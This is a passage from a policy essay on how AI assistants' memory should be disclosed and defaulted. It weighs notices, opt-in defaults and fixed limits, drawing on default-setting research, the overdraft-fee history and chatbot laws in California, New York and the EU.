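The AI label could not have taught people much, since 98 percent of the control group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Many probably did not know that it was meant to persuade them. Disclosing that intent also gave people a reason to doubt particular arguments as they read them, which a general remark about flattery may not do. The disclosure of intent was more useful than the AI label, but fewer people remembered it. At the end of the survey, 79.1 percent of the people who had seen it recalled it, compared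 with 97.8 percent for the AI label. In the control group, 29.5 percent said they had seen an AI label when there had been none. A company that evaluates its notices by asking users whether they remember them will therefore overestimate how well the notices work.

### California's three-hour reminder

California has made a reminder of this kind compulsory for some users, and EU law also imposes transparency duties. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take such a chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must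 also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

According to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Because users can sue, Skadden suggests companies may want to show the notice even if they believe many users will realise the chatbot is not human. This is sensible legal advice, but it means more people will see a notice telling them what they already know.

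The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes reminding every user that the chatbot is not human at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that. The enacted law keeps the three-hour reminder only for users known to be minors. A teenager who chats for twenty minutes ten times a day may never see it. One who talks late into the night may see it just after confiding something painful, because it appears on a timer regardless of the topic. Being told at that moment that nobody human is there could feel like a rebuff.

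SB 243 also does not require operators to tell users about memory, although memory helps bring a product under the law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reads the law's definition as likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, if they can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user asks them to. An assistant could remember a teenager's worries for months, and the operator would only have to disclose that it was a machine.

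The three-hour rule will soon be replaced. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which repeals the special rules for known minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the law as having broad support, including OpenAI's. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still requires periodic notices that the child is dealing with AI, in language suited to a child. But by default it also turns off memory between conversations for children and limits them to an hour per session. Only a parent can change either setting, so a child on the default settings would never reach the third hour.

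Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but these new duties do not begin until 1 July, so for six months California seems set to require neither the old reminder nor the new ones. SB 243 never required anyone to check whether its reminder worked, but under Adam's Law operators will have to run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features, first by January 2028 and then every two years.

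Lawmakers took up another chatbot bill before there was much evidence of how the reminder worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on that bill, quotes industry groups who objected that nobody had yet had a chance to see how SB 243, then twelve days old, worked in practice.

### Teaching people how assistants work

People who already understand assistants have less to learn from each notice. Newsom argued for education in 2025, when he vetoed a bill that could have kept many chatbots away from children. He wrote that adolescents need to understand "what AI is, how it functions", and how to judge what it produces. The argument applies equally to adults, many of whom have mistaken ideas about what an assistant stores.

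A good lesson would teach people what to ask, since the facts about any one product soon go out of date. Lin suggests asking where a product stores information and how the product reuses it. Someone who has learned to ask this will check past chats and connected apps as well as the list of saved memories. Lin also asks designers to build memory that people can inspect. Without it, even users who know what to ask could not find the answers.

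Education still leaves most of the work to the user. A product update caught even Willison unaware, and few people will take a course on memory and then keep up with the release notes. Those who do may still overlook a notice in the middle of a task, as the technically skilled browser users seem to have done. Lessons can improve the third step of the chain but do little to improve the first.

### How memory notices measure up

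Felt and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to follow the instruction "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". The first is something they can do straight away. A good memory notice would likewise appear when the stored fact matters, identify that fact and offer an obvious next step.

First-run notices come too early. People see them when they know least about the product and want to ask their first question, months before a stored fact affects a decision.

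Messages about saving are specific, but they too appear well before the decision. They can also become routine, as the people whose histories Dash and colleagues examined averaged about 26 saved memories each. A system that revises its notes in the background may have no natural moment to show such a message, and OpenAI's current help article on memory doesn't mention any. Anthropic's notice about sensitive topics is better because it appears only for those topics and lets the user decline. But it is still about what Claude saves, and the user must work out how that could affect later advice.

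ChatGPT's source display comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It can appear under the reply and identify a particular chat, memory, file or email. OpenAI says the user may then be able to correct or delete a saved memory, delete the chat, or mark the source as irrelevant. This would be enough for the owner of the underwater camera to find and fix a wrong model number.

The display is passive, though, like the phishing warning that failed nine times out of ten, and the person with the job offer may never open it. It is also missing from conversations shared through a link, so a friend asked for a second opinion would not see that a note about fear of failure had influenced the answer. Selecting "Don't mention this again" could also make the influence harder to spot, because ChatGPT then refers to the information less often while the original source remains.

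Even a complete list of sources would show only what went into the reply, but the person with the job offer needs to know what the advice would have been without the note. A better notice might read, "This answer used a note that you fear failure in career decisions", and include a button like Gemini's that produces a second answer without the note. Users could then judge the note's influence without learning how a language model works.

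But memory could affect many replies a day, while Chrome's improved warning appeared about once a month. By the hundredth notice about a preferred lesson length or a toddler's love of jellyfish, most people would have stopped reading them and would probably miss the one about the job. To keep their attention, the provider would have to show the notice only when a note might distort the advice. If it can recognise those cases, it could also leave the note out until the user asks for it.

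## The case for personalization that stays off until the user asks for it

A provider could go further and use no notes from earlier conversations until the user asks for memory. A company that wanted to keep notes about someone would first have to persuade them to agree. Digital-rights groups want a similar rule for online services in general, because they don't accept that doing nothing counts as consent.

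### What silence can mean

In January 2026, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, set out what it wants from the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the EU is preparing. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026), in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, write that people must "actively and knowingly choose" personalized content. Until they do, a service should offer all its functions without personalization. EDRi would ban settings that companies switch on in advance and prompts that return after someone has said no, and would require companies to make refusing as easy and visible as accepting. Companies would also have to prove that their personalization is necessary, fair and proportionate, whereas today a regulator has to prove that it is unfair. The European Commission has rejected default-off as a general rule, but the argument for it does not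 depend on European law.

The case for opt-in personalization starts from the company knowing more than the user. The company holds the data, runs the tests and designs the settings page, while the user may not know that the page exists. If personalization is on by default and the user leaves it on, the company cannot tell whether they agreed to it or never noticed it, as with an unread notice. Requiring the company to ask first gives the work to the party that understands the product and benefits when users agree. If the benefits to users are as clear as OpenAI's Singapore itinerary suggests, the company should not find it hard to persuade them.

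When memory is on by default, a high share of users with it on is poor evidence that they want it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how The New York Times raised the price of home delivery by 5 percent during a recession and kept 99.99 percent of its subscribers. An assistant managing editor attributed much of this to automatic renewal by credit card, saying of the subscribers that "they're literally not understanding what they're paying". The retention rate therefore doesn't show that 99.99 percent of them wanted to pay more.

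The technology industry reads public opinion differently. Project DISCO, an industry policy blog, cites an EU-wide survey in which nine in ten people knew that personalization requires some data tracking, and only 23 percent opposed the idea that services need their data for it. But someone can accept personalization and still want the company to ask first. People who know that a service uses their data may also not realize that a note about their fears could affect the advice they get about a job. Even if the 23 percent figure applied to an assistant's memory, 230 of every thousand users would object.

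EDRi's demand for a fully functional alternative is harder to apply to an assistant than to a shop or a news feed. An assistant with memory off has no record of which underwater camera somebody owns, so it will sometimes be less useful whatever the law requires. A workable version of the rule would let a company withhold only what depends on the stored information, such as Claude's monthly recap, and would bar it from giving people a weaker model for declining memory.

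### Why people keep what they are given

A setting's default matters because people often leave it unchanged, even when they dislike it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler built on this finding to develop an approach to policy they call libertarian paternalism. A government or employer steers people by choosing the default that suits most of them, but leaves everyone free to change it.

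Willis describes many reasons why people keep defaults, most of which involve effort, implied advice or loss aversion. Some of the evidence comes from a survey of employees who had kept their retirement plan's default and could give several reasons.

Effort includes finding the setting, working out what it does and changing it correctly. In the survey, 37.9 percent said they had never got around to choosing, and 19 percent had not known that they could. Researchers also watched well-educated internet users with privacy concerns try to turn off online tracking, and none managed to turn off as much as they wanted. Some switched a browser's tracking protection to "enabled" and thought they had finished, but they still had to make a list of the sites to block. A ChatGPT user who deletes a saved memory but keeps the old chat makes a similar mistake.

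People also treat a default as advice from someone who knows better. One in five of the employees believed their employer had endorsed the default. A new user may likewise assume that OpenAI or Anthropic turned memory on because most people are better off with it. If memory were off by default, though, some people who would benefit from it might assume it was risky.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, relative to one's current situation. One explanation is that people think first about what is good in their current situation, and come up with more reasons to keep it than to switch. Someone whose assistant has a year of notes about them thinks of everything it would forget, while someone who has never used the memory feature thinks of the privacy they would give up. The same person could sincerely defend either setting, so the company can learn little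 from their contentment a year later about whether it chose well for them.

### How far a default moves people

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined living in a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42 percent agreed to donate. Another imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they objected, and 82 percent remained donors. Changing the answer took one click, so effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent chose to donate. For organ donation, opt-out therefore came much closer than opt-in to what people chose when they had to decide. A company could run the same test on an assistant's memory feature, and a similar result would weaken the case for opt-in.

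The best-known success of this approach is in retirement saving. Many US employers offer a savings plan called a 401(k) and often add money of their own. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company where employees had to sign up to join the plan. The company then began enrolling new employees unless they declined, without changing the plan's economic features. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

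Many of them also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that very few employees had chosen before. The journal version, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), attributes this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the study's warning that, in simulations, such savers could have less in total after a few years than people whose plan required a decision. The default helped employees who would otherwise have saved nothing, but some saved less than they would have without it.

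Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. The effects varied widely and were larger where the default worked as implied advice or as the status quo.

Averages like this depend on which studies get published, and journals prefer striking results. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 publications on nudges of all kinds, including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, corrected for publication bias and got 0.04, an effect that would raise the number of people choosing an option from 50 in 100 to about 52. They found the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category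 that includes defaults.

DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by collecting the trials that two US nudge units had run, published or not. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Most of the nudge units' trials tested letters, emails and other messages, and hardly any changed a default, so the result applies more to notices about memory than to whether memory starts on or off.

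The effect of a default can also shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 people hired by nine firms in the year after the firms introduced automatic saving with 55,937 hired in the year before. Some firms enrolled employees automatically, some regularly raised contributions unless the employee objected, and some introduced both at once. Extrapolating from employees' first year suggests that these defaults raised saving by 2.6 percent of income. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent when the researchers followed employees for longer and accounted for what employees forfeited or withdrew when they left a job.

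Part of this drop happens because people leave jobs before they have earned the full employer contribution and take 42 percent of the balances in cash when they go, which has no parallel in an AI assistant's memory. But employees the firm had not enrolled also raised their contributions on their own over the years, which closed much of the gap. If memory were off by default, some of the people who would benefit from it would probably find it later, so they would lose less under opt-in than a count after the first month suggests.

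Automatic increases in contributions lost support as well. In a sample of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, but by the third date acceptance had fallen to 29 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest that acceptance was higher in another large set of plans because employees there noticed the dates less. Advice changed by a stored note is harder to notice than a smaller paycheck. Memory that is on by default may therefore stay on longest for people who never see how it changes their answers.

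### When a company wants people to leave the default

Employers, pension providers and most employees all gain when more people save. An AI company gains when users turn on memory, whether or not the users benefit, so a closer comparison is a default that businesses disliked.

In 2010, new US rules stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. Otherwise, the bank would usually decline the payment at no charge. Regulators cited the research on retirement saving and expected most people to stay with the default. They particularly wanted to help people who overdrew repeatedly. In one study of bank records from 2006, 14 percent of customers paid more than 90 percent of all overdraft fees.

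Customers paid an estimated $20 billion in 2009 for the kind of overdrafts the rule covered, and many banks tried to persuade them to agree to the fees. At one large bank, 53 percent of customers who used to overdraw ten or more times a year had agreed within months of the change, compared with 21 percent of those who used to overdraw fewer than four times a year. By one estimate, total revenue from overdraft fees fell by less than 15 percent.

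Willis shows how banks used the forces that usually keep people in a default to move them out of it. They made agreeing as easy as pressing a button on a cash machine. They made refusing tiresome, and in one survey almost half of those who had agreed did so partly to stop the marketing. They also began asking before the rule took effect, which let them present the fees as something customers already had, with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection".

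Many customers misunderstood the offer. Sixty percent of those who agreed said they did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though there was no such fee. In 2012, more than half of the people who had paid one of the newly restricted fees in the past year did not believe they had ever agreed to them.

Willis calls a default like this "slippery", and expects defaults to fail where a motivated company opposes them and can reach people as they decide, and where the options are confusing and people are unsure what they want. Advertising can be enough to reach them. When Sweden placed part of people's pension savings in a cheap default fund, the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away, even though the government ran the process for choosing another fund. An assistant company has much better access, because it reaches its users in every conversation and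 could have the assistant itself suggest turning memory on.

People may change a setting they don't understand if changing it is easy. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) distinguish the effort of making a change from the effort of learning whether to make it. If the change itself takes work, people tend to keep the default. If it takes one click but understanding it takes hours, they may click without understanding it, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call "uninformed opt-out". They report that about 60 percent of employees left the old retirement default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left the later default of 3 percent, many of them without the information that such a decision requires. A button labelled "Turn on memory" is similarly easy to tap, but users have a great deal to learn before they can make an informed choice.

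Still, the overdraft default worked at some banks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2013) found that the share of new accounts with consent to the fees ranged from single digits at some large banks to more than 40 percent at others. The same rule applied to all of them, so the banks' own conduct probably explains much of the difference.

The people who stayed with the default also seem to have gained from it. *Data Point* (Low, Nagypál and colleagues, 2017) looked at customers with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in a year, who held 9 percent of accounts and paid 79 percent of the fees. Among them, the typical customer who had not agreed to the card fees had only four fewer overdrafts a year than the typical customer who had, but paid 13 fewer fees. The CFPB put the difference in fees at almost $450. The two groups were similar in many respects, but may have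 differed in other ways that mattered.

The ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that 30.5 percent of frequent overdrafters had agreed to overdraft coverage, 2.5 times the rate among other customers. The American Bankers Association infers that these customers understand the service and choose it. Some surely do, but the surveys of confused customers make it hard to believe that all of them do. Nearly 70 percent of frequent overdrafters had stayed with the default. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used a decade of data from every bank and zip code in the US and concluded that the overdraft reform had left consumers better off, contrary to what prominent legal scholars had argued.

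A similar default for credit cards met less resistance. Card companies needed consent before charging customers for going over their credit limit, but the law also capped the fee, and most companies decided that persuading customers to consent was not worth the expense. Willis concludes that a protective default needs binding rules alongside it when a company has the motive and the means to undermine it. For memory, such a rule might restrict what a company can do with the notes after the user opts in.

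### Who asks the question

On an iPhone, an app's tracking across other companies' apps and websites is off unless the person allows it through a prompt that Apple controls. The developer can add a line explaining the purpose of the tracking, but cannot restyle the buttons or show the prompt again once the person has answered. According to *Apple and the Digital Fairness Act*, Apple cites the high refusal rate as evidence that the prompt gives people power, and warns EU lawmakers against rules that would discourage privacy-protecting defaults.

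Apple has its own interests, since it sells privacy as a feature of its devices and also sells advertising. But it does not depend on users saying yes the way the app developer does. No developer has as much control over this prompt as the banks had over their overdraft offers.

No third party controls how an AI company asks users to turn on an assistant's memory. OpenAI, for example, writes the invitation, chooses when it appears and benefits if the user accepts. EDRi's proposals on equal buttons and repeated prompts would impose by law some of the restraint that Apple imposes through its control of the phone.

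A protective default also works only if whoever holds the data cooperates. Microsoft once announced that the next version of its browser would ask websites by default not to track the user, and tracking companies promptly said they would ignore the request. An assistant's memory is simpler in this respect because the company that offers the switch also stores the data.

### A thousand users

Whether opt-in does more good than harm depends on how many people gain from memory, how much the others lose and how many of each change the setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 1,000 users. Memory saves 800 of them some repetition, a gain of 1 unit each, and gives the other 200 worse advice, a loss of 6 units each. In both groups, 90 percent keep whatever default they get.

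With memory on by default, 180 of the 200 people it harms keep it and lose 6 units each, or 1,080 in total. Of the 800 who benefit, 720 keep it and gain 720 units. Overall, users are 360 units worse off than if memory did not exist. With memory off by default, 80 of the people who benefit turn it on, and so do 20 of those it harms. The first group gains 80 units and the second loses 120. The net loss is only 40 units, although the other 720 people who would have benefited miss out on 1 unit each.

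The 90 percent figure changes the size of this difference but not its direction. If each harm were 4 units, universal memory would bring 800 units of gain and 800 of loss, and the two defaults would be equal. At 3 units, memory on by default would be better by 160 units. Someone defending the companies' current settings can accept the model and still argue that bad advice from memory is rarer or milder than assumed here.

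The case for leaving memory off by default is even stronger if the people it harms are also the least likely to change a setting, and there is good reason to expect this. The teacher who retypes the class details every Sunday notices the lack of memory each time, and may eventually ask whether there is a better way. The person who receives timid career advice notices nothing wrong, and so has no reason to look for a switch. Suppose 98 percent of the people harmed keep whatever default they are given, compared with 88 percent of those who benefit, so that the average across all users is still 90 percent.

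| Design | Benefit and have memory on | Harmed and have memory on | Gain | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default, everyone equally likely to switch | 720 | 180 | 720 | 1,080 | −360 |
| Off by default, everyone equally likely to switch | 80 | 20 | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| On by default, those harmed switch least | 704 | 196 | 704 | 1,176 | −472 |
| Off by default, those harmed switch least | 96 | 4 | 96 | 24 | +72 |
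| Off by default, company persuades many | 320 | 140 | 320 | 840 | −520 |

At these rates, opt-in leaves users better off overall because memory harms very few of the people who turn it on. Opt-in's advantage over memory that is on by default grows from 320 units to 544.

The bottom row follows the overdraft case. Memory is off by default, but the company persuades people to turn it on, including 40 percent of those it would benefit and 70 percent of those it would harm. The result is worse than if memory had been on by default and everyone had been equally likely to turn it off. Banks aimed their offers at frequent overdrafters because those customers paid the most. An assistant company might produce the same pattern unintentionally. The people who confide most in an assistant may be the most willing to accept an offer to turn memory on, and they also give it the most material that could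 distort its advice.

The total does not show how unevenly the gains and losses are distributed. In the top row, 720 people are slightly better off and 180 are much worse off. EDRi argues from rights, so it would have reason to object to that trade-off even if the total were positive.

### Making everyone choose

A company could require each new user to say yes or no to personalization instead of setting a default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll and colleagues studied a US firm that at first made new employees decide whether to join its retirement plan, and later left them out unless they enrolled. Three months after being hired, 69 percent of the employees who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those who did not have to. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring a choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs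 differ widely, but that it works less well than a good default when people know too little to judge.

All of these conditions apply to memory. People put off looking at settings, and a chronically ill person who wants every recipe adjusted has different needs from someone who mentioned a rash once. But users who don't understand how the assistant works know too little to judge which setting suits them.

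In the thousand-user model, if 80 percent of each group chose the setting that suited them, 640 people would gain and 40 would be harmed, for a total of +400 units, better than anything in the table. If everybody guessed, the total would be −200. Just over 58 percent would have to choose correctly to beat the opt-in result of −40, and about 64 percent to beat the +72. People did no better than guessing about Google's browser warning, even after the company had rewritten it in plain language, so they may not reach even these seemingly modest rates.

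Forced choice also helped the banks. Regulators let them require new customers to accept or decline overdraft fees before opening an account, and Willis thinks this may be why new customers accepted more often than existing ones. New users of an assistant, like people opening a bank account, want to get through setup quickly, and they have not yet had a conversation that would be useful for the assistant to remember.

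The company could wait a few weeks instead, then show the user one of their own questions answered twice, with and without facts from their earlier chats. This would teach them more than a description of the feature. But to prepare the comparison, the company would have to search and use their earlier chats before they had agreed to memory.

### Fitting the default to the person

A default fitted to each user has the same problem on a larger scale. Memory would start on for the teacher and off for the person whose fears might skew the advice. If a company could sort people correctly 80 percent of the time and everyone kept the setting they were given, the result would be +400, the same as a successful active choice, without asking anyone a question.

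However, the company could find the 200 people whom memory would harm only by looking for signs of anxiety, illness or loneliness in what users type, which is itself profiling. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want to ban both consent screens that adapt to what a company has inferred about someone and personalization based on sensitive traits, so their rules would leave little room for such a system. A user who discovered that memory was off because the software had classified them as fragile could also reasonably find that more intrusive than a note about gluten.

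Companies can tailor defaults to users more crudely, without studying anyone. Anthropic does this by topic, leaving notes about health off, and OpenAI does it by account type, leaving the newer memory off in hospital workspaces. A company could also ask one question at sign-up, such as whether the assistant should ever bring up personal matters from earlier conversations, and use the answer to set several defaults.

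Crude rules will misclassify some people and some facts. Software could label a note that someone fears failure in career decisions as health, work or neither, and that label would determine whether the assistant kept the note.

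## The case for limits that no setting removes

A provider could also build the assistant so that it never uses a note about a user's fear of failure to answer a question about a job, whatever the user has agreed to. This limit would protect people who don't read notices or open the settings. Banks persuaded many customers to give up a protective default, but a provider can't persuade users to turn off a limit that has no setting.

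The invented thousand-user example shows roughly how effective a limit has to be. With memory on by default, users gained 720 units and lost 1,080. Suppose the provider adds a limit that prevents all the bad advice but also blocks a quarter of the useful reminders. The harm disappears and the gain falls to 540 units, compared with a net gain of 72 in the best case for opt-in. If the limit prevents only half the bad advice, the remaining 540 units of harm cancel the gain, so it has to prevent more than half for memory to benefit users overall.

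### Walls around a conversation

In ChatGPT, a project is a folder of related chats. OpenAI says that with project-only memory, those chats can refer to one another but not to chats outside the project, and outside chats cannot refer to them. Someone who kept every question about the job offer in such a project would get advice that did not draw on what they had told ChatGPT elsewhere during a bad week. They would also have to mention their gluten allergy again when planning lunch with the new employer. Because the restriction depends on where a chat is stored, the software does not have to determine whether a fear of failure counts as a health matter.

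Locking a chat in ChatGPT stops its new messages from personalizing regular chats, but the locked chat can still use ordinary memory, so notes from a year ago can still affect its answers. ChatGPT also keeps anything it remembered before the user locked the chat. If the user permanently unlocks it, the whole conversation may feed memory again.

The assistant saves no memories from a temporary chat, but the user has to open one before typing anything. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that this doesn't help people who realise only afterwards that they want the assistant to forget what they said. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which the assistant may then use for memory, so a user who wants to keep the advice has to give up the protection.

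OpenAI designed these barriers but leaves users to decide when to use them. Someone who has never thought about memory will ask about the job in an ordinary chat, where the barriers don't protect them.

### What an assistant should not write down

Users don't have to decide whether Claude's memory should store items such as account numbers and immigration status, because Anthropic bans it. Most people lose little by retyping an account number, but someone who spends months on a visa application has to explain their status in every new chat. The ban applies even if that person understands how memory works and wants their status stored. Anthropic can reply that explaining again takes one sentence, while exposure of someone's immigration status could do lasting damage. That argument is weaker for facts that are less dangerous and more useful, such as allergies, which may be why Anthropic lets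 users choose whether to store those.

People also want assistants to forget things that are not on any company's list. Xu and colleagues asked 146 US adults about times they had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorted the 179 incidents they collected into 15 categories. One was emotionally vulnerable experiences, which privacy laws and company policies do not usually single out. A fear of failure would fit that category better than health. The last 50 participants added no new category, so the 15 categories may be fairly complete for people like these. But the survey included only people who had wished an AI would forget something, so it cannot show how common the wish is.

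Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a gate between the conversation and the memory store. The user selects categories once. When FENCE detects one of them in a later conversation, it keeps information from that conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in its current reply, and the user can override the gate case by case.

Fifteen people did the same task with FENCE and with the usual method of deleting memories afterwards. They said FENCE was easier to use, understand and trust, and they liked making one decision at the start instead of many later. All of them used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted to keep something out of its memory, so they already knew why they might need to block some memories. A naive user would have little idea what ticking one of the 15 categories would change. A provider could tick some of them for everybody, and Xu and colleagues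 call for shared policies on what AI should not remember, so that people don't have to protect themselves one memory at a time.

Any limit defined by topic depends on software recognising the topic. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations, 40 of which contain something they want forgotten, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It blocks 38 of the 40 and misses 2. It also blocks 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so more than half of the conversations it keeps out of memory are ones the user would have liked it to remember. Raising the detector's sensitivity would catch the last two but also block more harmless conversations about things like recipes and travel plans.

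### Software that withholds, instructions that ask

A note that the software never retrieves cannot affect the reply. If the software retrieves the note and adds an instruction not to use it, the model may still use it. FENCE combines the two approaches, because a fallible detector selects what a gate outside the model blocks.

The flexibility of instructions is an advantage because people's objections to memory are often about timing. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, which are chatbots designed for an ongoing relationship. Six interviews were exploratory and eight were about memory, so the findings on memory illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does.

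One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the interviewee had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. In one role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Banning whole categories of memories would have prevented these interruptions, but it could also have removed memories that people enjoyed, such as a companion's question about whether the last batch of jasmine had dried. Some interviewees complained instead that the system ignored things they had deliberately told it.

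Guo and colleagues turned these accounts into Reconsider, a set of instructions for the model. For each remembered item, the model checks whether it is still true, the user would permit its use, it adds anything and the present moment justifies using it. The model also decides how much of the item to use. It can then ignore the item, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask the user first.

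Guo and colleagues tested Reconsider on 80 scenarios with five models and had two language models judge the resulting 400 pairs of replies. Reconsider won about 60 more pairs than it lost with one judge, and about 92 more with the other. The advantage was not statistically clear for the GPT and Claude models, and the judges' scores varied with the family of the model they were judging. Guo and colleagues have not yet asked people which replies they prefer. They also state that Reconsider only instructs the model and does not control its access to the information.

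Reconsider's option of using information without saying so suits companions better than advisers. One interviewee liked it when a character repeated a familiar gesture without comment. The person with the job offer needed the assistant to leave the note out or say that it was using it.

### Memories with an expiry date

Software can enforce a time limit without understanding what a fact means or when to bring it up. When a ChatGPT user turns off chat-history memory, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. This limit applies only after the user turns the feature off, so it doesn't protect people who leave it on.

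The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) limits what generative AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation can remember about users under 18. Operators may not use information about health, well-being or personal matters that they acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts narrow uses such as customer service. Parents cannot lift the restriction, whereas California's Adam's Law lets a parent turn memory back on for a child. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law voids contract terms that waive liability, including those users accept by clicking "I agree".

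New York's youth AI chatbot safety law restricts how operators use sensitive information about a minor's health but does not ban storing it (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). However, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, she said that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" such information (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

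Brinsa adds that the law does not define a session. If every new chat is a new session, the twelve-hour limit matters only when someone keeps writing in the same chat for longer than that. The operator would then have to remove what a teenager confessed the day before from the model's context, even though the teenager could still read it on the screen.

The losses from such limits could be serious. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the allergy to warn the child. The chatbot could still tell every child who asks that the bar contains peanuts, but a general remark is easier to ignore than a reminder of the child's own allergy.

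Lawmakers elsewhere have considered other time limits. The *Youth AI Privacy Act one pager*, from Senator Markey's office, describes a proposed US law that would let chatbots personalize replies to minors only with recently collected data. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly defines "ephemeral mode" as a setting that permanently deletes a conversation from the operator's systems within 48 hours. Unlike a ban on use, deletion also protects against leaks and later changes of policy. But a student would lose an unfinished essay along with anything they had confided while writing it.

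### What the EU KIDS Act would forbid

The European Union may go further than New York by limiting memory regardless of subject. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. It is not yet law, and it overlaps with the planned Digital Fairness Act.

The chatbot rules apply to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, a category broad enough to include a homework assistant. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner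 responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

A separate memory rule in the proposal would bar providers from using information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

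Roeingh calls this rule a prohibition in one place and says in another that it applies "by default". If minors or their parents could change that default, the rule would be a protective setting, open to the kind of pressure banks applied. "By default" may instead refer to how the provider treats people whose age it doesn't know. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. On that reading, no setting would turn memory back on for a child.

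The safety exception, which New York's memory rule lacks, exists because forgetting can be dangerous. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a system that has lost the conversation. But to use the exception, a provider has to keep what children disclose and compare it with what they write later, so it would still hold some of the sensitive data that the limit on memory is meant to keep it from storing.

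The test for dependency is much less clear than the memory rule. Some behaviour is easy to condemn, such as a chatbot acting upset when a child leaves or presenting itself as irreplaceable. But a child may also return to the same companion every day, confide in it and take comfort from it without obvious harm. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a model can seem like a friend simply because its training made it warm and agreeable. New York's ban on flattery is similarly unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would be encouragement or an offence.

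Vague rules can do harm even if nobody enforces them harshly. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) opposed the New York bill, arguing that its subjective definitions would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI. CCIA represents companies that would have to comply, but a provider facing a large fine for each violation has a reason to make its tutor curt or withdraw it. Some supporters of regulation share the concern about vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes a single set of rules for companions and general chatbots, but asks for protections that are "clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice".

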